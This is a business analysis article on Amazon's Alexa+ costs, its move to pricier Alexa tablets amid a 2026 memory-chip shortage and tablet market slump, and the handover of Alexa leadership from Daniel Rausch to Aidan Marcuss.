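Amazon has spent billions rebuilding Alexa, and Alexa+ is unprofitable, according to the Reuters launch report on KSL. Alexa+ probably also costs more to run than the older Alexa, because a large language model has to interpret each request and may run several times for a multi-step task. Prime members pay the same however much they use it. Amazon says that people now talk to Alexa two to three times more, which is a good sign for the product but also raises Amazon's running costs.

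Alexa's costs may grow further. Business Insider saw planning documents for Moonraker, an unreleased project to let Alexa carry out long chains of tasks. The Next Web's *Amazon’s secret ‘Moonraker’ project pushes Alexa into the AI-agent race* reports that the documents projected more than $100 million in 2026 for GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Android Authority's *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* (2026) reports that Amazon employees were debating whether to delay the project or scale it back.

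Amazon could recover the money in several ways:

- **Subscriptions.** In 2024, Bank of America's analysts assumed that Alexa had 100 million active users and that 10% of them would pay $5 a month. This would bring in $600 million a year, according to Fortune (2024). At the $19.99 Amazon now charges, the same 10 million people would pay about $2.4 billion. But Prime costs less and includes Alexa+, so the real income from separate subscriptions is probably far lower.
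- **Prime.** Alexa+ earns money here only if it persuades people to join or to stay. To cover $1 billion of spending on the assistant, Amazon would need about 7.2 million yearly memberships that it wouldn't otherwise have, even before it pays for those members' deliveries and films.
- **Shopping.** Amazon designed Alexa+ to play a bigger part in purchases, according to Ars Technica's *Alexa’s survival hinges on you buying more expensive Amazon devices* (2025). A tablet suits this better than a speaker because customers can see the product and the price. But they can also just open Amazon's shopping app, so the old problem of deciding which sales to count remains.
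- **Advertising.** Amazon will remove the lock-screen ads from the smaller tablets for $20. It presumably doesn't expect to earn much more than that from showing them to a typical owner.

### Making money on the tablet itself

When Panay came from Microsoft in 2023, his new colleagues expected a move upmarket, but he rejected the idea at a meeting with thousands of engineers, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). In autumn 2025 he said that Amazon's affordable products were just as important as the expensive ones, although most of the devices he had just presented cost more than before. A year later, Amazon is moving upmarket in tablets, as his colleagues expected. The cheapest new one costs $230 and the Fire line is ending.

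Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has also become less willing to accept losses on devices, according to Newser. Higher prices help because one Alexa Tablet 11 brings in as much as two of the Fire HD 10s that Amazon sold in 2026, so Amazon could sell half as many tablets without losing hardware revenue. But it would reach fewer of the households that its old business model relied on for later purchases.

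The tablets can't pay for Alexa, though. At a 10% profit margin, Amazon would make $33 on a $330 tablet. If it sold tablets at the rate it shipped them in the second quarter of 2026, roughly 2.5 million a year, it would earn about $85 million a year. That is less than the projected GPU bill for Moonraker and tiny compared with past losses of $5 billion a year. Even a margin three times as large would cover only a small fraction of such losses. The higher prices can, however, stop the tablets from adding to them.

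Amazon wants income after the sale as well as the higher price. Oliver Schwuchow, who also reviewed the 12 Pro, writes in mobiFlip's *Amazon startet mit Hardware ganz neu durch* (2026) that most of the company's new products have some extra feature that works only with the Alexa+ subscription.

### The memory shortage

Manufacturers shipped 33.6 million tablets worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, 12.3% fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC's *The Tablet Market Hits a Wall* (2026). Shipments in the United States fell by 31.6%. IDC attributes almost all of the worldwide drop to AI data centres taking memory and storage chips that would otherwise have gone into consumer devices. Amazon, which runs one of the largest cloud businesses, is among the companies building those data centres.

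Samsung raised prices by $40 to $280 on nearly all its tablets in April, and Lenovo raised them by $30 to $70 on several of its own. In June, Apple raised the price of every iPad, in several cases by 20% or more. Consumer shipments fell by 13.5%, but shipments to businesses and schools, which often replace devices on a fixed schedule, fell by only 5.9%. American buyers also faced tariffs. IDC expects these to hurt Samsung and Lenovo less than some other companies, because they manufacture outside China.

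A shortage like this affects cheap tablets most. If memory costs $30 more per tablet, the increase is 19% of the price of a $155 Fire HD 10, but only 6% of the price of a $500 Alexa Tablet 12 Pro. The research firm Omdia expected manufacturers to put their limited resources into premium models and rely more on services for revenue, according to ICTbusiness. Amazon's October launch broadly fits that forecast.

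The shortage can't have been Amazon's original reason, because work on the tablets began in 2024. In August 2025, well before the price rises, Reuters described a $400 tablet, which MacDailyNews' *Amazon set to dump Fire OS for Android in Fire tablets* (2025) noted would cost nearly double Amazon's top model. The shortage has made the plan look better timed than it was. It may also have pushed up the final prices, in which case part of the increase goes to chip makers rather than Amazon.

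### Why Amazon's share fell from 8% to 1.9%

Reuters reported that Amazon's share of the world tablet market fell from 8% to 1.9% in a year. The table shows these shares as units and adds the year before, using IDC figures from KSL and from IDC's *Product Refreshes and Inventory Pull-In Ahead of Tariffs Led to Growth* (2025).

| Second quarter | Tablets shipped worldwide | Amazon's share | Amazon's shipments |
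|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 33.8 million | 3.0% | 1.0 million |
| 2025 | 38.3 million | 8.0% | 3.1 million |
| 2026 | 33.6 million | 1.9% | about 0.6 million |

Amazon's shipments fell by almost 80% in a year, but from an unusually high level in 2025. IDC thinks Amazon may have brought in extra stock that year because its Prime Day sale came just before an expected tariff announcement. IDC counts tablets sent to distributors as well as to customers, so its figures can include tablets still in a warehouse. One quarter later, Amazon was out of the top five in IDC's table in NCN Magazine (2025), which means it shipped fewer than 2.5 million tablets.

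Amazon shipped a little over a third fewer tablets than in 2024, while worldwide shipments barely changed.

The shipment figures also cast doubt on IDC's claim that the memory shortage explains nearly all of the worldwide drop. Manufacturers shipped 4.7 million fewer tablets than a year earlier, and Amazon accounts for about half of that decline. If much of Amazon's fall resulted from stockpiling in 2025, as IDC itself suggests, then a sizeable part of the worldwide drop has a cause other than the shortage.

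Amazon may also have been running down its stock of Fire tablets. A company that plans to replace a whole line in October has good reason to order fewer of the old models in spring, and by mid-October Amazon expected to sell the rest within weeks. But IDC doesn't mention this, and Amazon had updated the Fire HD 10 earlier in the year, so it hadn't stopped making Fire tablets.

The shortage probably contributed too, since IDC says the biggest manufacturers can secure memory that smaller ones can't. 9to5Mac reports that, by Omdia's count, manufacturers outside the top five together shipped 23.5% fewer tablets in the second quarter. Amazon's shipments fell much more than that, so something particular to Amazon must also have contributed.

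### The third quarter

The market got worse over the summer. Omdia counted 32 million tablets shipped in the third quarter, 23% fewer than a year earlier and the lowest number in nearly three years, as Sellers reported in *Apple’s iPad still dominates the global table market* (2026). Apple's shipments fell by 27.5% to 11.6 million. Amazon wasn't in the top five. Fifth-placed Huawei had 5.7% of the market, so Amazon shipped fewer than about 1.8 million tablets.

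These numbers aren't directly comparable with IDC's. For the third quarter of 2025, Omdia counted 16 million iPads and IDC counted 13.2 million. The numbers also don't include any Alexa Tablets sold to customers, because the quarter ended two weeks before the tablets went on sale. At most, they include some early stock on its way to warehouses.

Omdia expects supplies to tighten further in 2027 and sees little chance of a real recovery before 2028. It says shortages left manufacturers with few meaningful upgrades to offer, so people put off buying, according to Telecompaper's *Tablet shipments slump 23% to three-year low in Q3*. Amazon's new line could attract some of those buyers.

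### Will people pay more for an Amazon tablet?

Google Play removes the most common objection to Amazon tablets, but it doesn't give people a reason to choose one. Before the launch, BGR's *Why There's Simply No Need For Amazon Fire Tablets Anymore* (2026) pointed out that people don't need an Amazon device to use Amazon's content. The same is true of the Alexa Tablets, since a Samsung owner can read Kindle books, watch Prime Video and talk to Alexa+ in its app.

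Jonnalagadda thinks that Amazon has succeeded where Google failed for 15 years, and that its tablets may be the best choice for someone who wants a good Android tablet for everyday use. Google's record is weak, but Amazon faces stronger competition from Samsung and Lenovo. Samsung had 17.5% of the market in the second quarter. Lenovo's shipments grew by 26.2% while the market shrank, and IDC credits that growth to tablets designed more for work. On these figures, Lenovo shipped about six times as many tablets as Amazon. Amazon's better argument is that its rivals' tablets have become more expensive, so its own prices stand out less than they would have a year ago.

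Prime members already pay for Alexa+, so they can use it on the tablet at no extra charge. They can also use it on an Echo or a phone, so it might determine which tablet they buy, but it is unlikely to make them want a tablet.

Siegler, however, argues that half of the iPad's success comes from developers who make apps for it, and he doubts that Amazon can get them to do the same for large Android screens. Even Meta eventually had to release Instagram for the iPad, though it took 15 years. Reviewers' complaints about stretched phone apps support him. App support matters a lot for the 12 Pro, which Amazon sells for work and drawing, but much less for a Tablet 8 used for books and films.

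Amazon's reputation for low prices is a bigger problem. After the second quarter of 2025, IDC analyst Anuroopa Nataraj said that many people treat a tablet as a secondary device and will wait for a deal. She said that some people do buy premium tablets, but they are choosy about brands, and only a few top companies have the reputation to justify the price. Amazon has taught its own customers to wait by offering large discounts. In August 2025 it was selling the $139.99 Fire HD 10 for $89.99, according to MacDailyNews. Good reviews can change a reputation, but this usually takes more than one generation of a product.

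Some buyers also have little use for Alexa. For years people have used it mostly for timers and weather reports, which suggests that there are many such buyers, and Alexa+ may not change all their minds. Schwuchow, who has used it for a while, finds that the old basic functions often work worse than before, though he is only one user. People who dislike the assistant can ignore it on these tablets, but they would be paying for a tablet whose main distinguishing feature they don't want.

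Shipments of plain slate tablets fell by 19.8% in the second quarter, while those of tablets with detachable keyboards fell by only 6.1%. The 12 Pro, with its optional keyboard, is closer to the second group, but shipments in that group fell less largely because of business customers, and Amazon has mostly sold tablets for the home. The Tablet 8 faces the most difficult market, because IDC thinks folding phones are starting to reduce demand for tablets of 8 to 10 inches.

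The higher prices make sense as a way to stop selling hardware without a profit, and this could work even if Amazon sells few tablets. The evidence that they will win back Amazon's lost market share is much weaker.

### Sales since the launch

The tablets reached several European countries on 19 October, five days after North America (Mullick, 2026), so fourth-quarter market figures will be the first to include them. IDC (2026) reported on the previous year's fourth quarter in late February. Amazon's total will probably mix the new tablets with the last of the Fire stock, so it will be of little use for judging sales of the Alexa Tablets unless IDC separates the two.

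Holiday discounts will make the total harder to interpret. Discounts helped lift worldwide tablet shipments to 40.9 million in the last quarter of 2025, when Apple in particular cut prices. If Amazon cut the Tablet 11's price by about 36%, as it did with the Fire HD 10 in August 2025, the tablet would cost around $212, less than the Fire Max 11's full price in 2023. Amazon would probably sell many more at that price, but it would lose much or all of the margin the new strategy is supposed to provide.

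## Who took over Alexa, and what is known about the reshuffle?

Amazon chose Aidan Marcuss, who was running Fire TV, to take over from Daniel Rausch in November 2026 as head of Alexa and the Echo speakers. It confirmed the change on 9 October after Reuters asked, but declined to add any detail. Nearly everything publicly known about the change comes from one short Reuters report, which Dunya News carried.

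Under the plan, Rausch will leave the Alexa unit in November and return to the devices and services division "in another capacity" in 2027. Kevin Keith, who wrote Amazon's launch post for the tablets, keeps his current job and temporarily takes on Marcuss's former duties.

### The gap between Rausch's two jobs

Rausch leaves his old role in November, though some summaries of the news say that is when he starts a new one. Depending on the exact dates, he could be away for about a month or for more than a year. Amazon hasn't said what he will do in between. The word "return" suggests some kind of leave, though the company hasn't called it that.

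By early December there seemed to be no public report that Marcuss had started, and none that named Rausch's next role. The handover probably went ahead, since companies rarely announce the day an executive starts a new job and nobody has reported a change of plan. Still, Amazon promised the November date in October and has not since confirmed that the handover took place.

### Rausch, Marcuss and Keith

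Rausch has worked at Amazon for 17 years. His profile on The Org, a site that collects company charts, is titled *Daniel Rausch* and lists earlier jobs in Kindle product management, smart-home products and Alexa's mobile business. It gives his title as vice president of Alexa and Fire TV, whereas Reuters lists Alexa and Echo. The profile is undated and not a strong source, but if the title was once correct, Amazon has had one person in charge of both Alexa and Fire TV before.

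He had run Alexa and Echo for more than three years by October 2026, a period that includes most of the work on Alexa+. Amazon demonstrated an early version in September 2023, repeatedly delayed it, and opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States almost two and a half years after the demonstration. Former employees told Fortune (2026) that the language model behind the demonstration was far from state-of-the-art, and research scientists said Amazon lacked the data and specialised computers to train and run a leading one.

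Rausch also usually explained Alexa in public. He was still doing so in June 2026, when he discussed on a podcast why the new assistant needed a completely new architecture (Automated's *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era*, 2026).

Marcuss is much newer to Amazon. He was corporate vice president of Windows and Windows Cloud at Microsoft, according to Thurrott's *Ralf Groene Now Leads Design for Amazon’s Devices and Services*, and joined Amazon in early 2025 as vice president of Fire TV, advertising and the app store. His most recent product there was a Fire TV stick, released in September 2026 to mixed reviews. His reported career doesn't include running a voice assistant, but he will know Alexa because people use it on Fire TV.

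Reuters describes Keith as a product and marketing vice president, while his launch post calls him "Vice President, Devices". His temporary duties include the Amazon Appstore, which Google Play has largely replaced on the tablets he introduced. Amazon hasn't said whether it is looking for a permanent head of Fire TV or may divide the work differently.

### The devices and services division

All three men work in the division that Panos Panay has run since October 2023, when he arrived from Microsoft. Alexa was already part of the division under his predecessor, Dave Limp, who also oversaw the Echo hardware, according to GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle.

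It isn't public whether Rausch, Marcuss and Keith each report to Panay directly or through someone else. Thurrott says that J Allard, a vice president and former Xbox leader, reports directly to Panay, but doesn't say this of Marcuss.

The Alexa group that Marcuss inherits grew in October 2025, when Panay merged several teams and moved the team that works on Alexa for cars into the group. He also promoted Tapas Roy, a vice president for Fire TV products and engineering, to run device software and services (Reuters, *Exclusive-Amazon loses devices VP and member of elite CEO advisory*, 2025).

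The table combines these reports with what Amazon has said about its AI teams. Some entries date from 2025 and may be out of date.

| Area | Person in charge | Part of Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa and Echo | Rausch, then Marcuss from November 2026 | Devices and services, under Panay |
| Fire TV, advertising and the Appstore | Marcuss, then Keith for the time being | Devices and services |
| Device products and marketing | Keith | Devices and services |
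| Device software and services | Tapas Roy | Devices and services |
| Design of devices and services | Ralf Groene | Devices and services |
| Nova models, AI chips and quantum computing | Peter DeSantis | Separate organisation, under Jassy |

### Who builds the models

Marcuss is taking over an assistant whose most important component, Amazon's Nova models, comes from outside his division. The team that builds them is called AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could learn and reason about as broadly as a person. In December 2025, Andy Jassy put that team under DeSantis, a 27-year Amazon veteran from the cloud business who reports directly to Jassy. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics and AI researcher, took charge of research on the base model, according to Jassy's memo, which Amazon published.

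In the same memo, Jassy announced that Rohit Prasad was leaving the company. Prasad had joined in 2013, in Alexa's early days, and later led the creation of Nova. Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025) describes the AGI team as overseeing both Nova and "the digital brains" of Alexa, so some of the work on the assistant may also have moved to DeSantis. The exact boundary between his teams and Panay's isn't public.

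Anthropic supplies Claude, and Amazon's cloud business runs Bedrock, which hosts both families of models. According to Amazon, a routing system sends each request to the model that suits it best, balancing accuracy and speed. In TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*, Rausch called the system "model agnostic" and said Alexa had access to everything on Bedrock. Bedrock also includes tools for fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose), so the Alexa group could adapt a model without building one.

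If Alexa+ kept misunderstanding requests to change a calendar, Marcuss's engineers could rewrite the model's instructions, fix the connection to the calendar or send those requests to a different model. If none of the available models handled them well, Marcuss would have to persuade DeSantis or Anthropic to improve one. Jassy is the first person in Amazon's chain of command with authority over both Panay's division and DeSantis's organisation.

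There has been upheaval in the model teams too. In July 2026, Amazon told CRN that it was cutting some jobs in the AGI organisation, Wade Tyler Millward reported in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (2026). Amazon didn't say how many. A week later, Business Insider's sources said the company was phasing out most of its main Nova models, including the high-end Premier and Omni, and moving resources to a new effort under Abbeel to build a model that could compete with the best. Amazon replied that it was still investing in Nova and generally supported its models for long periods, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs* (2026).

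The effect on Alexa+ is hard to judge because Amazon doesn't disclose which Nova models it uses for which requests. Customers might not notice if Amazon replaced one. But Marcuss is starting while Amazon's own next model is still in development, and he doesn't control when it arrives.

### Did the tablet launch cause the change?

News of the change came a day after the launch, before the tablets were on sale, so Amazon can't have been reacting to sales. It also had little or no outside opinion of the finished product to react to, since Engadget's review appeared only on 15 October. The date of the news also depended on Reuters, because Amazon confirmed the change in reply to the agency's question and might otherwise have announced it later or not at all.

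Rausch's title didn't cover tablets either. He was responsible for the assistant on them, but Keith introduced the devices. If Amazon's leaders had been privately unhappy with the tablets, Keith would have been a more obvious person to lose responsibilities, but he gained some.

### A planned handover

The best-supported explanation is that Rausch had finished a long project and Amazon had arranged for him to move on. Alexa+ was open to all American customers, the tablets were out, and he was due to stay until after the announcement of five home devices on 28 October. Amazon already had a successor and says Rausch will return.

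Rob Williams, Roy's predecessor in device software, left his post two days after Amazon's autumn showcase in 2025. His departure also looked sudden, but he wrote on LinkedIn that he had been working on his exit all year and had stayed to see the launches. The autumn launches are a natural time to change leaders in this division because the year's main products are finished.

At least four people ran Alexa before Rausch, one of them for five years, so a change of leader after a little more than three years isn't remarkable.

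Neither Amazon nor Rausch has said that they planned it this way. The temporary arrangement for Fire TV also doesn't quite fit the idea, because with months to prepare, Amazon might have found a permanent replacement for Marcuss as well. And the release wasn't really complete, because Alexa+ was still in early access in several countries in July.

### A closer link to television and advertising

Marcuss has run television and advertising, and his experience of earning money from television could help Alexa, which is unprofitable and needs both an audience and income. Alexa and Fire TV are already moving closer together. Alexa+ is free on compatible Fire TV devices, and the new Echo Show 16 uses Fire TV's software.

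But Marcuss is giving up Fire TV and advertising. If Amazon wanted to combine them with Alexa, the simplest way would have been to let him keep them, but it gave them to Keith. The words "for the time being" could mean that Marcuss will get them back or, just as easily, that Amazon is looking for someone new. It's also unclear how much of Amazon's advertising he ran. The title probably refers only to advertisements on Fire TV and other devices.

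A simpler explanation for his promotion may be that Panay thinks Fire TV's managers are good. Roy also came from Fire TV, so the business has now supplied two of the division's senior leaders in about a year.

### Dissatisfaction with Alexa's results

Some public facts could be held against Rausch. Alexa+ arrived late, and in 2025 Reuters wrote that the project had no clear path to profitability. On 28 October 2026, less than three weeks after the news about Rausch, Amazon cut about 250 jobs in devices and services, mostly in software development. Cherie Robinson, a human resources vice president in the division, told employees that the decision followed a thorough review of the division's structure, according to *Amazon cuts 250 jobs in devices unit* (Quasim, 2026).

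None of this shows that Amazon blamed him. Alexa had been losing money for years before he took charge. The former employees who spoke to Fortune complained mainly about the language model and the computers for training it, and Prasad had led Amazon's central AI work since mid-2023. The division had already had several rounds of layoffs, and Amazon didn't say whether the latest one affected Alexa. The same review could have led to both the job cuts and the change of leadership, but Robinson's message, as reported, was only about the cuts.

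Rausch's return to the same division makes a serious falling-out less likely, since Amazon could have let him go, but it doesn't rule out a milder disappointment. Companies sometimes promise an executive an unspecified future role to make a removal look better. Until Amazon names the job, outsiders can't tell whether it is a promotion, a sideways move or a smaller role.

### Panay's choice of people

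Panay may also have wanted someone he chose himself. Rausch had been at Amazon for about 14 years when Panay arrived, and had probably just started running Alexa. Marcuss joined later, in the same week as Groene, who had designed Surface computers with Panay at Microsoft. Panay was responsible for Windows in his last years at Microsoft, so he and Marcuss presumably knew each other.

New leaders often recruit former colleagues, and that could be true here alongside any of the other explanations. But no one has reported that Panay pushed Rausch out to make room for one. Roy was already an Amazon vice president when Panay promoted him, so having worked at Microsoft isn't the only way to get a senior job in the division.
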